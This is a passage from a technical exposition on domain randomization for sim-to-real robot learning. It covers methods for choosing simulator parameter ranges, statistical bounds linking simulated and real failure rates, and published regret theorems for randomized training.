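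The envelope stays the same, but p shifts towards environments where the policy behaves unusually. Unusual behaviour is an imperfect sign of trouble, since a policy that has correctly adapted to a heavy puck will also move differently. The samplers can also get stuck on impossible tasks. When Mehta and colleagues let the engine strength of their simulated lander go as low as 6, the samplers concentrated on strengths below about 8, where a safe landing was nearly impossible, and the policy got worse. The team could see the problem in the samples, which is an advantage over uniform draws, and they raised the lower limit.

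"Active Domain Randomization" tested its method on a small four-jointed arm that reached for targets and pushed a puck, deliberately varying motor strength and puck friction. Each training method supplied five policies, and each policy attempted 25 goals in every condition. The paper reports that active randomization did as well as uniform randomization or better, with less spread. The 125 attempts per condition come from only five separately trained policies, so they give less information about the training method than 125 separately trained policies would.

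Tiboni and colleagues' own method, DORAEMON, goes back to widening the ranges, but treats it as a single optimization problem:

maximize the entropy of p, subject to P(success under p) ≥ α

They set α, the required success rate, to 0.5. After each batch of training episodes, the algorithm looks for a wider distribution that still meets the requirement, and a further constraint keeps each change small. It saves time by reusing the training episodes. Suppose that 80 of 100 episodes had high friction and the policy succeeded in 72 of them, while 20 had low friction and it succeeded in 8. To estimate the success rate under an even split, the algorithm counts each high-friction episode 0.625 times and each low-friction episode 2.5 times:

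(72 × 0.625 + 8 × 2.5) / 100 = 0.65

This exceeds 0.5, so the even split would be acceptable. The estimate depends heavily on 20 episodes and may be too optimistic. If the success rate turns out to be below α, the algorithm falls back to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate.

The real-world test used the box with the shifted centre of mass. The team varied 17 parameters in simulation and counted a push as successful if the box ended within 3 cm of its target. In the table, LSDR is an earlier method that learns a training distribution to do well over a fixed reference range.

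| Training method | Success over the widest simulated ranges | Real success, 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 13% |
| Widest ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| Automatic domain randomization | 30% | 27% |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

DORAEMON beat automatic domain randomization by 2.6 standard errors, though its lead over LSDR could easily be due to chance. Tiboni and colleagues think automatic domain randomization did poorly because it widens the ranges slowly, with each test episode providing information about at most one end of one range. That might have mattered less with OpenAI's computing budget.

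The simulated and real success rates rank the five methods in the same order and never differ by more than nine points, a much closer match than for the block-turning hand. One likely reason is that the team tested the real arm on boxes with different centres of mass, the parameter the task was designed around. The real conditions therefore varied much as the simulated ones did, at least in that parameter, so the real tests were more like a set of draws from p than repeated trials of a single environment.

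All the simulated figures in that table come from one fixed distribution, which matters because when the algorithm chooses the ranges itself, the failure rate over those ranges doesn't measure how good the policy is. Tiboni and colleagues illustrate their method with a cart that has to balance on a slope. If the cart can push with at most half the force of gravity, it can hold its position on slopes of up to 30°. A perfect policy would succeed in half its episodes if p spread evenly over slopes of up to 60°, and with α at 0.5 the algorithm could widen p that far. The average failure rate would be 50% because of the setting of α, and a worse policy would end up with the same failure rate over narrower ranges.

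### Fitting the ranges to the robot

None of these methods looks at the real robot while it shapes p. Other methods do, starting from recordings D of the commands sent to the robot and its resulting motion. In Bayesian terms, they replace the engineer's initial distribution with

p(ξ | D) ∝ p(ξ) × P(D | ξ)

Here P(D | ξ) is the probability of those recordings if ξ were the true setting. Refitting shifts weight toward settings that reproduce the recorded motion. If the simulator is right for some ξ and the initial distribution was reasonable, this gives a Bayesian justification for treating reality as a typical draw, which widening p does not.

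Tiboni and colleagues divide such methods by how they get their data. Online methods run policies on the robot, update the parameter distribution p and repeat. SimOpt (Chebotar and colleagues, 2018) is an online method that adjusts the distribution to reduce the difference between simulated and real trajectories. Offline methods such as DROPO, from Tiboni's group, use a fixed set of recordings. BayesSim (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) estimates the distribution over parameters directly by probabilistic inference.

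An online method needs repeated access to the robot and an early policy that won't damage it, but it collects data about the motions the policy uses. Mehta and colleagues warn that tuning the simulator to the target this way can lead to overfitting. An offline method is safer and can use old recordings, perhaps from a human operator, but it can't learn about contacts or speeds missing from them.

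Different combinations of parameters may also fit the same recordings. When a robot pushes a block along a table at constant speed, the force depends on the product of the block's mass and its friction coefficient. A 0.2 kg block with a coefficient of 0.5 needs the same force as a 0.4 kg block with a coefficient of 0.25. A fitted distribution should therefore link the two parameters. If the simulator draws them independently, it will sometimes combine a mass of 0.4 kg with a coefficient of 0.5, which requires twice the force the robot measured.

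Structural error causes more serious trouble, because the fit then has no correct value to find. The robot finger with coupled joints, in the idealised version where the inner joint bends through its full 90° before the outer one starts, makes this concrete. Suppose the simulator assumes that the inner joint always takes a fixed share s of the total bend u, and ignore the joint limits. If the recordings cover total bends from 0° to 180° evenly, the least-squares fit to the inner joint's angle q is

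s = Σ u·q / Σ u² = 11/16 ≈ 0.69

At a total bend of 90°, the fitted simulator puts the inner joint at 62°, while the real joint is at 90°. Collecting a hundred times as many independent recordings would make the fitted distribution about ten times narrower but leave it centered on the same wrong value.

The result also depends on which motions the recordings contain. If they stop at a total bend of 90°, s = 1 fits every recording perfectly. The simulator then predicts that the outer joint never moves, which is badly wrong as soon as the finger closes further. An online method's estimate would shift from 1 towards 0.69 once its policy began to close the finger further. An estimate that keeps changing with the motion is a sign that no single value is right and that the simulator needs a new mechanism, as OpenAI's did.

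Fitting the ranges to the robot narrows them, which conflicts with widening, but engineers can use two distributions. They can train on wide ranges, which seem to make policies more adaptable, and then forecast the real failure rate with the narrower, fitted distribution.

### Using failures to choose new simulations

A robot's failures are another source of real data. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina et al., 2025) uses a model that predicts the outcome of a robot's skills, such as whether pushing an object will leave it inside a box. When the real outcome differs from the prediction, the robot builds a rough simulation of the scene and repeats the action there. If the simulated outcome matches the real one, the error was in the prediction model, not the simulator. The system then creates 20 simulated scenes that resemble the failure, picks actions for which the model's predictions are uncertain,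 and trains the model further on the results.

The team tested this on a task of organizing objects on a table, with 300 simulated trials for each method. The original model had trained on 40,000 simulated actions and succeeded in 11% of trials. Adding 2,000 untargeted examples raised the success rate to 16%, while adding the 20 targeted ones raised it to 86%. Much of the gain came from the search method, since adding targeted examples from two simpler searches raised the rate to only 45% and 53%. On the real robot, success was around 80%, with ten trials per method for each number of objects.

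These results show that extra simulated data can help very little when it comes from the wrong part of the family. They don't show that targeting closes the reality gap, because Huang and colleagues' system doesn't try to learn from failures it attributes to the gap. It labels a failure this way when the simulated outcome doesn't match the real one. When the team added noise to the robot's 3D camera data, simulated and real outcomes differed more often and the success rate fell.

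## When does a simulated failure rate bound the real one?

However an engineer gets the distribution p, she can test a finished policy in as many simulated episodes as her computers allow. Suppose it never fails in 3,000 episodes. Because those episodes are simulated, the result bounds the real failure rate only when combined with a premise about the real robot. We can use elementary probability to work out how tight a bound each premise gives.

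### What a clean test establishes

Let the simulator draw a fresh ξ from p for every episode and run the frozen policy once in each. Write F̄ for the average failure rate, E_{ξ∼p}[F(ξ)]. Each episode then succeeds with probability 1 − F̄, and because the draws are independent,

P(no failure in N episodes) = (1 − F̄)^N

If the average failure rate F̄ were 0.1% or more, the chance of 3,000 clean episodes would be at most 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. So 3,000 clean episodes show with 95% confidence that F̄ is below 0.1%.

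In general, to rule out a rate of η or more with a chance of error no greater than δ, the engineer needs

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − η))

clean episodes, which is 2,995 for the figures above. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, were among the control theorists who derived this result in the 1990s. The number of simulator parameters doesn't appear in it, so a simulator with 95 of them needs no more episodes than a simulator with two.

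A clean test also needs far fewer episodes than a precise measurement. *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, by Bai, Tempo and Fu, quotes the Chernoff bound, which gives a number of episodes that is enough to estimate F̄ to within a chosen margin, whatever the value of F̄. For a margin of 0.1 percentage points and 95% confidence, that number is about 1.8 million.

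Each episode needs a new environment because reusing environments makes the bound much weaker. Suppose the engineer draws only 30 environments, runs 100 episodes in each, and sees no failures. A policy that always fails in 1% of environments and never in the rest would pass all 3,000 episodes 74% of the time, since 0.99^30 ≈ 0.74. She can conclude with 95% confidence only that F̄ is below 9.5%.

Repeated attempts weaken the test too. If a team trains twenty policies, each with an average failure rate of exactly 0.1%, and tests each on its own 3,000 episodes, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) analyses procedures that lengthen the test with each attempt and use fresh draws every time. Under one such schedule, the first policy must complete 3,494 episodes without a failure and the tenth must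 complete 8,099. The team can then be 95% confident that every policy it accepts has an average failure rate below 0.1%, however many it tries.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good policies. A policy with an average failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a failure. Alamo and colleagues therefore also derive sample sizes for tests that allow some failures. By the binomial formula they start from, a test of about 10,500 episodes that allows five failures gives the same guarantee as 3,000 episodes without a failure, and the 0.05% policy has a 57% chance of passing it. The engineer has to choose the number of allowed failures before seeing any results.

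### Pockets that the test misses

Suppose that the policy always fails inside a pocket of environments that holds 0.05% of p, and never fails elsewhere. The 22% is then also the chance that all 3,000 episodes miss the pocket. If they do, the engineer correctly concludes that F̄ is below 0.1%, since it is 0.05%. But if the real robot lies in the pocket, it fails in every episode. Doubling the test to about 6,000 episodes gives a 95% chance of hitting this pocket, but the test could still miss a smaller one.

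Bai and colleagues give an extreme example of how much accepting a small risk can widen the range of allowed parameter values. They study a control system with four uncertain parameters, which is stable if disturbances to it die away. They note that a box around the nominal values must be very small to contain only stable settings. They drew 4,603 settings at random from a box at least 6.25 million times as large and found all of them stable, which gives 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of the large box is unstable.

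Yet the large box contains settings that the team knew were not stable. Whenever the first parameter is exactly 0.01, the system has a disturbance that never dies away. Those settings form a slice with zero volume, so any number of random draws has zero probability of landing on it, even though a real system with that value would still have the disturbance.

The size of a pocket also depends on how the engineer chose p. Bai and colleagues call the measured share of failures "meaningless" without some reasoning behind the distribution, because a distribution can be chosen to include only bad settings or none. Even the choice of scale matters. The 2018 robot hand's joint damping was drawn from 0.3 to 3 times nominal on a logarithmic scale, which puts 52% of draws below nominal. A linear scale would put 26% there. If a policy failed exactly when damping was below nominal, switching to the linear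 scale would halve its average failure rate.

Bai and colleagues propose the uniform distribution as a solution and prove that it is optimal in a worst-case sense. That doesn't settle the matter, as they more or less acknowledge, because the optimal distribution in their first theorem is whichever one the engineer used to define the volume of a set of parameters. The theorem therefore favours uniform draws only after she has chosen the scale on which they are uniform.

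### Designs chosen from the sampled environments

So far the policy has been fixed before the test. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) proposes a way to choose a design and obtain a guarantee from the same draws. The engineer draws N environments, called scenarios, from p and finds the best design that meets her requirements in all N. The earlier formula no longer applies, because she chose the design using the same environments that would test it.

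Calafiore and Campi's method covers convex problems, which are roughly those in which any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) explains that if the design in such a problem has d adjustable numbers, at most d of the draws determine the answer. The engineer could delete the others without changing the result.

That fact leads to a short proof. Pick any d of the N draws and find the design they determine. If this design fails in more than a share η of p, the remaining N − d draws are fresh tests of it, and it passes them all with probability at most (1 − η)^(N−d). There are C(N, d) ways to pick d draws from N, so

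P(chosen design fails in more than a share η of p) ≤ C(N, d) × (1 − η)^(N−d)

The first factor grows much more slowly than the second shrinks, so the probability falls quickly towards zero as N increases. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a convenient formula based on a sharper proof:

N ≥ (2/η) × (ln(1/δ) + d)

They apply it to a controller that uses measurements of a disturbance to cancel its effect on a system's output. The problem has three adjustable numbers, two in the controller and one that serves as a limit on the variance of the output. With η at 1% and δ at one in ten billion, the formula asks for 5,206 draws. The resulting controller keeps the variance at or below 1.16 in all but at most 1% of the environments, weighted by p. (The simpler bound above gives a chance of error below one in a trillion in this case.)

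Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so this guarantee doesn't cover the policies in the robot experiments. Even if it did, a network with a million parameters would need about two billion draws for an η of 0.1%. Freezing the network and testing it in 2,995 fresh environments achieves the same η with far less work.

For both convex problems and frozen policies, the guarantee covers a share of p but doesn't identify which environments make up the rest. Campi and colleagues describe the method as accepting robustness against the large majority of situations instead of all of them. They note that p sometimes measures how likely each situation is and sometimes only "the relative importance we attribute" to it. In the second case, the 1% in "all but 1%" isn't the probability of any event on a real machine.

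### One robot somewhere in the envelope

If membership holds, the real failure rate is F(ξ*). Membership alone doesn't bound that rate, because ξ* could lie in a small pocket of high failure rates that barely affects the simulated average. Also assuming that F changes gradually helps, because a robot with a high failure rate must then have neighbours with high failure rates, which raise the average.

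To make this exact, suppose that F changes by at most L per unit of distance near ξ*, and that a share ν of p lies within a distance ε of ξ*. Every environment in this neighbourhood then has a failure rate of at least F(ξ*) − Lε. The environments outside it can't contribute less than zero to the average, so

F̄ ≥ ν × ( F(ξ*) − Lε )

and rearranging gives

F(ξ*) ≤ F̄/ν + Lε

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves a lemma of the same form about a trained policy's loss of reward.

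Leibovich and colleagues' version of membership required only that ν be positive. That condition is too weak because the real failure rate can be up to 1/ν times the simulated average, and ν is often tiny.

Suppose p is uniform and the neighbourhood covers 20% of each parameter's range. With two parameters, ν is 0.2², or 4%. If the average failure rate is 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 failure-free episodes to establish, the real rate is at most 0.25% + Lε. With ten parameters, ν is about one in ten million and the first term is 977. The bound then gives no information, because a failure rate can't exceed 1.

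The table shows the first term, F̄/ν, for the same average of 0.01%. In the last column, the engineer has doubled every range but the neighbourhood is still the same physical size, so the neighbourhood covers only 10% of each range.

| Parameters | Original ranges | Ranges twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 100% |
| 5 | 31% | no information |
| 10 | no information | no information |

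Widening the ranges therefore makes it more plausible that reality lies inside them, but it loosens the bound on the real failure rate even if the simulated failure rate stays the same. Randomizing a quantity that the engineer already knows loosens the bound for no gain. For example, the automatic ranges for the block-turning hand ended with gravity between 6 and 14 m/s². If the neighbourhood allows gravity to differ from its true value by 0.1 m/s², it covers 2.5% of that range, so this one parameter multiplies the first term of the bound by 40. Fixing gravity at its true value during the test removes this factor, whatever range the engineer used in training.

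The figures also assume that the real robot is well inside the ranges. If it sits at the edge of one range, half of its neighbourhood falls outside. In the two-parameter example, the first term is 1% instead of 0.25% for a robot at the edge of both ranges. With ten parameters, a robot at the edge of all ten ranges has only about a thousandth of its neighbourhood inside them.

More computing can compensate for small ν up to a point. To bring the first term down to 0.25% with ten parameters, the average failure rate has to be below about 2.6 in ten billion, and showing that takes about 12 billion episodes without a failure. If each episode lasts eight seconds, OpenAI's 2018 machines would have needed about two months at the speed they reached in training. Each extra parameter multiplies the number of episodes by five, so the same test with fourteen parameters would take more than a century.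 The test also requires a policy good enough to complete every episode without failing.

The second term is Lε. If we measure each parameter as a fraction of its range, a neighbourhood covering 20% of each range has a radius ε of 0.1. If the failure rate can change by at most 5 percentage points when every parameter moves across its whole range, L is 0.05 and Lε adds 0.5 percentage points. The real rate in the two-parameter example is then at most 0.75%.

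A smaller neighbourhood would reduce the second term but increase the first, so the engineer has to balance them. With L equal to 1, the best radius is about 0.037 and the bound is 5.5%. For a less gentle policy, with L equal to 10, the best bound is much worse, at about 26%.

Values of L that high are plausible for grasping. A gripper that always squeezes with the same force drops an object when friction is below a threshold and holds it otherwise. Its failure rate jumps between 0 and 1 at the threshold, so no finite L applies. Sensor noise and small variations in the grasp turn the jump into a steep slope, which makes L finite but still large.

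If membership holds, F is a property of the simulator, so the engineer can study L without the robot. But she can't establish L from samples alone, because F can change arbitrarily steeply in a narrow region between two sampled settings. Searching for the worst setting directly doesn't easily avoid the problem either. Bai and colleagues point out that the number of random draws needed to land close to the worst setting generally grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten parameters and the 20% neighbourhood, a 95% chance of landing there at least once takes about 29 million draws.

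Knowing the robot better helps most. If the engineer can measure every real parameter closely enough, she can restrict the policy's tests to settings within ε of the measured robot. Then ν is 1, and the real failure rate is at most F̄ + Lε, however many parameters there are. In this case, randomization covers only the remaining measurement error.

### A fleet of robots

A manufacturer with thousands of robots may care about their average failure rate more than about any single machine. Let q be the distribution of the real robots' parameters, and suppose that q is never more than κ times as dense as p. The fleet's average failure rate is then

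E_{ξ∼q}[F(ξ)] ≤ κ × E_{ξ∼p}[F(ξ)] = κF̄

The bound holds because the left-hand side adds up F(ξ) with weights from q, each of these weights is at most κ times the corresponding weight from p, and F is never negative. The proof doesn't assume smoothness, so the bound applies even to a gripper with a sharp friction threshold.

Suppose there are ten parameters, p is uniform, and the real robots are spread evenly over half of each simulated range. Their density is then twice that of p in each parameter, so κ is 2^10, or 1,024. A simulated average failure rate of 0.001% therefore bounds the fleet's rate at about 1%. The fleet reaches this limit only if every simulated failure falls where the real robots are. If the failures lie near the edges of the ranges and the robots near the middle, the fleet fails much less often, but the bound is still about 1%.

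If the manufacturer knows q exactly, she doesn't need κ, because she can draw the simulated robots from q and measure the average directly. The bound is useful when she knows only roughly how the robots vary but can argue that they aren't too concentrated anywhere.

That argument is harder to make than it looks, because κ depends on how the parameters vary together. Suppose friction and motor strength are each spread evenly over half of their simulated ranges. If they vary independently, κ is 4. If wear links them so tightly that, for any given friction, motor strength stays within a tenth of its simulated range, κ is 20. If friction determines motor strength exactly, the real robots all lie on a line to which p assigns zero probability, and κ is infinite. Measuring each parameter separately gives the same two ranges in all three cases.

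If a share ρ of the fleet lies outside the simulated ranges, those robots could at worst fail every time, so the fleet's average failure rate is at most κF̄ + ρ. The formula for clean tests applies to measured robots as well as to simulated episodes. If a manufacturer measures 59 randomly chosen robots and finds them all within the simulated ranges, it can be 95% confident that ρ is below 5%. The bound on the fleet's failure rate is then about 6%, and most of that comes from measuring so few robots. The 59 measurements also do little to confirm the value of κ in ten dimensions.

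A low average failure rate across the fleet doesn't guarantee a low rate for each owner. If the average is 1%, one robot in a hundred might still fail every time.

### One robot as a typical draw

The typical-draw reading is the special case in which q and p are the same, so κ is 1 and the expected real rate is F̄. This case also allows a bound that needs no confidence level. Suppose the robot's first real episode is added to 3,000 simulated ones. If the robot is a draw from p, nothing distinguishes its episode from the rest, so each of the 3,001 episodes is equally likely to be the only failure. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The chance that every simulated episode succeeds and the real one fails is therefore at most 1/3,001, or about 0.03%.

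This is the chance, before the test, that both happen. Once a policy has passed, the chance that it fails on the robot also depends on how good the team's policies usually are, just as the meaning of a positive medical test depends on how common the disease is.

The argument also covers only the first real episode, because the second uses the same robot and so isn't a fresh draw from p. Suppose a policy always fails in a region with 0.1% probability under p and never fails elsewhere. In a company's fleet of 1,000 robots drawn from p, about one is in that region, so the company sees failures in about 0.1% of all episodes. Someone who owns a single robot drawn from p has a 99.9% chance of never seeing a failure and a 0.1% chance of seeing one in every episode. The expected failure rate is the same for both, but only the company can rely on seeing a rate close to it.

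Some researchers instead treat p as a statement of belief. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes it as a prior for the real robot's unknown parameters. The fleet bound still applies if q is what the engineer actually believes about those parameters and p is the distribution she simulated. If her beliefs are uniform and independent, and she widened ten ranges to twice the width she considers plausible, her expected real failure rate could be up to 1,024 times the simulated average, even if she calls the wider distribution a prior.

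### What has to be true of the real system

| Premise | Conclusion | What to check in reality |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is frozen and each of 3,000 clean episodes uses a fresh draw from p | The average failure rate over p is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence | Nothing, because the conclusion concerns only simulation |
| The problem is convex and the design is the best one for N draws from p | The design fails in at most a share η of p, with confidence 1 − δ | Nothing, for the same reason |
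| The robot matches some ξ*, a share ν of p lies within ε of it, and F changes by at most L per unit of distance there | The real failure rate is at most F̄/ν + Lε | That the simulator can reproduce this robot, and how far its parameters are from the edges of the ranges |
| Every robot in a fleet matches some ξ, and their distribution is at most κ times as dense as p | The fleet's average failure rate is at most κF̄ | The parameters of many robots, including how they vary together |
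| One robot is a random draw from p | Its expected failure rate is F̄ | How the robot came to have its parameters, and whether that process matches p |

The last three rows all assume that some setting of the simulator reproduces each real robot. With structural error they fail, however good the simulated results are. Suppose a policy always rests a corner of the block where the real hand's palm has its screw hole. Every simulated palm is smooth, so F(ξ) is 0 for every ξ, and F̄ and L are both 0. The neighbourhood bound would be 0/ν + 0 = 0 for any ν, and the fleet bound would be κ × 0 = 0 for any finite κ, yet the real hand might jam every time. Further simulation can't reveal the problem, because the simulator would produce the same results if the real palm were smooth.

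The remedy is to add a term for the mismatch. Let F_real be the real failure rate, and let ξ* now stand for the simulated setting that comes closest to the robot. If F_real differs from F(ξ*) by at most Δ, then

F_real ≤ F̄/ν + Lε + Δ

For a fleet, the bound becomes κF̄ plus the average of Δ over the robots. For one typical draw, it becomes F̄ plus the expected Δ. A related term appears in work by As and colleagues, who note that estimating it properly requires data from the real system.

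The clean-test formula can also help bound the gap between real and simulated responses. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) describes a method that compares the two responses for N randomly drawn combinations of state and command and records the largest difference. With confidence 1 − (1 − η)^N, at most a share η of all combinations differ by more than that. For a share of 5% and 95% confidence, 59 comparisons are enough. Extending the limit from most states to all states again requires smoothness, which *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) relies on. These limits on differences in motion don't directly bound the difference in failure rates, since a finger that lands 2 mm off may have no effect on one grasp and ruin the next.

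An engineer can also skip the simulator. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) notes that its statistical bounds also apply when the "simulation" is a physical robot repeating a task. By the formula for clean tests, 299 real episodes without a failure put the real failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, without needing ν, L, κ or Δ. The fleet example needed about 300,000 clean simulated episodes and a value for κ to reach a similar figure. The bound from real episodes covers only the robot tested, under the test conditions, but at eight seconds each the 299 episodes take about 40 minutes, not counting resets.

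Bounds from simulation are therefore most attractive for failure rates too low to test on the robot, but at those rates Δ becomes the obstacle. To claim a real failure rate of 0.001%, the engineer has to know that Δ is even smaller. Establishing this by counting real failures would take at least as many episodes as testing the robot directly, which is about 300,000, or four weeks of continuous running. A tendon-driven hand would probably need repairs well before the end, so the last episodes would no longer test the same robot as the first.

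## What do the published theorems guarantee?

The bounds so far took the policy as given. Other theorems cover the policies that domain randomization produces. Most of these bound the reward a policy loses or the cost it incurs on the real robot, rather than how often it fails. They rest on quite different assumptions about reality.

### Loss compared with the best real policy

Chen and colleagues model the simulator as a set of M environments and assume that one of them is exactly the real one, which is the membership reading. At the start of each training episode, the simulator picks one of the M at random. The policy doesn't know which one it got, but it sees the state at every step and remembers everything since the start. An episode lasts H steps, and each step earns between 0 and 1 points. Chen and colleagues also assume that training works perfectly, so the policy has the highest average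 score over the M environments that any policy with memory could have. Their theorems then limit

loss = best expected score any policy could get in the real environment − this policy's expected score there

The loss is measured against a policy designed by someone who knew which environment was real, so a small loss doesn't mean few failures. If the best possible policy for a worn robot hand still drops the block in a fifth of its episodes, a policy with no loss may drop it just as often.

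The limit depends on the diameter D, which measures how quickly a robot can get from any state to any other. For every pair of states, some policy must make the trip in at most D steps on average. For any set of M environments with diameter at most D, the theorem is

loss ≤ constant × D √( M³ H log(MH) )

A policy can earn at most H points, so it can't lose more than H, and the theorem is informative only when its right-hand side is below H. If we ignore the constant, that happens when H exceeds D²M³ log(MH). With 100 environments and a diameter of 10, this is about 2.6 billion steps. OpenAI's hand acted about twelve times a second, so it would take nearly seven years to reach that number, and its friction and masses would have to stay the same throughout. Even after a trillion steps, or about 2,600 years, the bound would still allow an average loss of almost 6% of the maximum reward.

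Real policies probably do much better than this bound, which has to hold for the worst possible set of 100 environments. OpenAI's policy, for example, had usable information about the block in its memory after five seconds. The theorem's growth rate is more useful. The loss grows no faster than about √H, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. We would expect a square root from a policy that learns as it goes, because the error of an estimate after n observations is typically proportional to 1/√n, and adding up 1/√n over H steps gives about 2√H.

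This result requires a policy with memory. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and in one environment only the left button earns a point, while in the other only the right one does. A policy without memory can at best press each button half the time, which loses H/2 points. A policy with memory can press one button, see whether it earns a point, and choose the right button from then on, so it loses at most one point.

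Chen and colleagues prove a slower growth rate when the environments are easy to tell apart. For every pair of environments, there must be some state and action after which the probabilities of the next state differ by at least δ in total. For example, if a push makes the block slip 30% of the time in one environment and 55% in another, the probabilities of slipping and of not slipping each differ by 0.25, so δ is 0.5. The loss then grows only with powers of log H. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, tighten this to

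loss ≤ constant × D M³ log(MH) log²(S/δ²) / δ⁴

where S is the number of states. The division by δ⁴ makes the bound very large for ordinary horizons. With M = 100, D = 10, δ = 0.5 and 1,000 states, it falls below H only after about 340 billion steps, again ignoring constants. The general theorem gives the better bound until H is far larger still.

The √H in the general theorem can't be improved without such an extra condition. Chen and colleagues prove that for any policy, there is a set of M environments, one of them the real one, in which the policy loses at least a constant times √(DMH). The upper and lower bounds grow with H at the same rate, but with M = 100 and D = 40, the upper bound is a few thousand times the lower one. The true worst case could therefore be much milder than the seven-year figure implies.

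### How the proof works

The proof doesn't require anyone to work out what the trained policy does. It compares the policy with a hypothetical one that is easier to analyse:

1. Construct a policy with memory that loses at most C points in every one of the M environments.
2. Its average loss over the M environments is then also at most C.
3. The trained policy has the highest average score, and so the lowest average loss. Its average loss is therefore at most C.
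4. A loss can't be negative, so the loss in any single environment is at most M times the average. The loss in the real environment is at most MC.

The last step uses the same reasoning as Markov's inequality, so it has to allow for the possibility that the real environment is one where the policy performs poorly in exchange for better average performance.

The remaining task is to construct the policy in step 1. When the environments are easy to tell apart, the policy visits the most informative states, eliminates environments that don't match what it observes, and then follows the best policy for the one that remains. When some environments are nearly identical, it may never identify the real one, but it doesn't need to, because nearly identical environments require nearly the same behaviour. For this second case, Chen and colleagues use methods from the theory of learning in a single unknown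 environment, where the loss is known to grow like √H.

Real simulators have continuous parameters, so they can produce infinitely many environments. Step 4 then gives the neighbourhood bound again, C/ν + Lε, now for lost reward instead of failures. C depends on a measure of how complicated the set of environments is, instead of on √M. Chen and colleagues show that some smoothness condition of this kind is necessary, because without it the loss can grow in proportion to H even when the environments have a simple mathematical structure.

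### Failures that cannot be undone

A finite diameter means that the robot can recover from every state. Chen and colleagues call this assumption natural and give the example of a mechanical arm, which can always move back to an earlier position in a fixed time. But a drone that has crashed can't fly back to where it was, and a robot hand can't pick up a block that has fallen on the floor. For these robots the diameter is infinite, so the theorems don't apply.

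Chen and colleagues prove that the loss can then grow in proportion to H. In the example of the machine with two buttons, suppose that the wrong button now breaks the machine, so that it never earns another point. The policy can learn which environment it is in only by pressing a button, so memory can't help it choose the first one. Any policy therefore has at least a 50% chance of breaking the machine in at least one of the two environments, and its expected loss there is about H/2 or more.

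An engineer could restore a finite diameter by having someone put the block back after each drop. If this takes half a minute, the diameter is at least 360 steps at twelve steps a second. With M = 100, the bound is then informative only after more than four trillion steps. More importantly, a drop now counts in the theorem as a half-minute delay, which may be right for a toy block but is clearly wrong for a collision with a person.

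The theorems are weakest for the failures that matter most in a safety test, because they allow the policy to make mistakes early on as long as it learns from them. A clean safety record requires that the policy never make certain mistakes, even early on.

### Fitting the distribution to real recordings

The factor of M in the proof comes from giving every environment the same weight. Refitting the weights to recordings from the real robot can therefore improve the bound. Fickinger and colleagues analyse this for offline methods such as DROPO. Each recorded transition consists of a state, an action and the state that followed. The method chooses the mean and spread of a normal distribution over the simulator parameters to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible.

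Their main theorem is that, as the number of recordings grows, the mean converges to the real robot's parameters ξ* and the spread converges to zero. The assumptions include the following:

- The real robot matches some setting ξ* of the simulator.
- The recordings are independent samples from one fixed way of operating the robot. The team show that a weaker condition, which allows successive recordings to depend on each other, is enough for the basic result.
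- The parameters lie within known limits, and the simulator's predicted probabilities change continuously with them.
- Only a distribution concentrated entirely on ξ* reproduces the real robot's behaviour.
- Every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability density under every distribution the method might choose.

Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that the last condition rules out ordinary normal noise, and they prove that a weaker one is enough for the basic result. The condition that only ξ* fits is harder to relax. They prove that when several settings fit equally well, as with the mass and friction of the sliding block, the fit converges to the set of distributions that the recordings can't distinguish. Collecting more of the same recordings won't narrow that set.

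The 2025 paper also claims that fitting improves the bound on the loss by a factor of up to M compared with uniform randomization. Changing step 4 of the proof shows why. If the fitted distribution gives the real environment a weight of at least one half, the loss there is at most twice the average, so MC becomes 2C. The table shows how long an episode must be before each bound is informative, assuming a diameter of 10 and twelve steps a second, and ignoring constants.

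| Environments | Equal weights | Half the weight on the real environment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 100 | 7 years | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 9,500 years | 9 days |

This is a large improvement in the bound, though the policy's actual loss may improve much less. The theorem guarantees that the real environment eventually has half the weight, but it doesn't give the number of recordings this takes. A later version of the paper, retitled *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, concentrates on the convergence results.

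This is an odd guarantee for domain randomization because, in the limit, the fitted spread is zero and the policy trains in a single simulator that matches the robot exactly. With finite data and an imperfect simulator, shrinking the spread too early is dangerous, and the 2025 paper proposes a version of DROPO with a bonus for keeping the distribution wide. The team reports that this version estimated the parameters more accurately in a simulated lifting task.

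Fickinger and colleagues also consider what happens when the real robot matches no setting. The fit then converges to whichever distribution predicts the recordings best, and the real loss satisfies

real loss ≤ loss in the fitted simulator + 4H²τ

Here τ is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the real and fitted probabilities of what happens next. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. The fitted simulator in this theorem effectively draws new parameters at every step, whereas ordinary domain randomization keeps them fixed for an episode.

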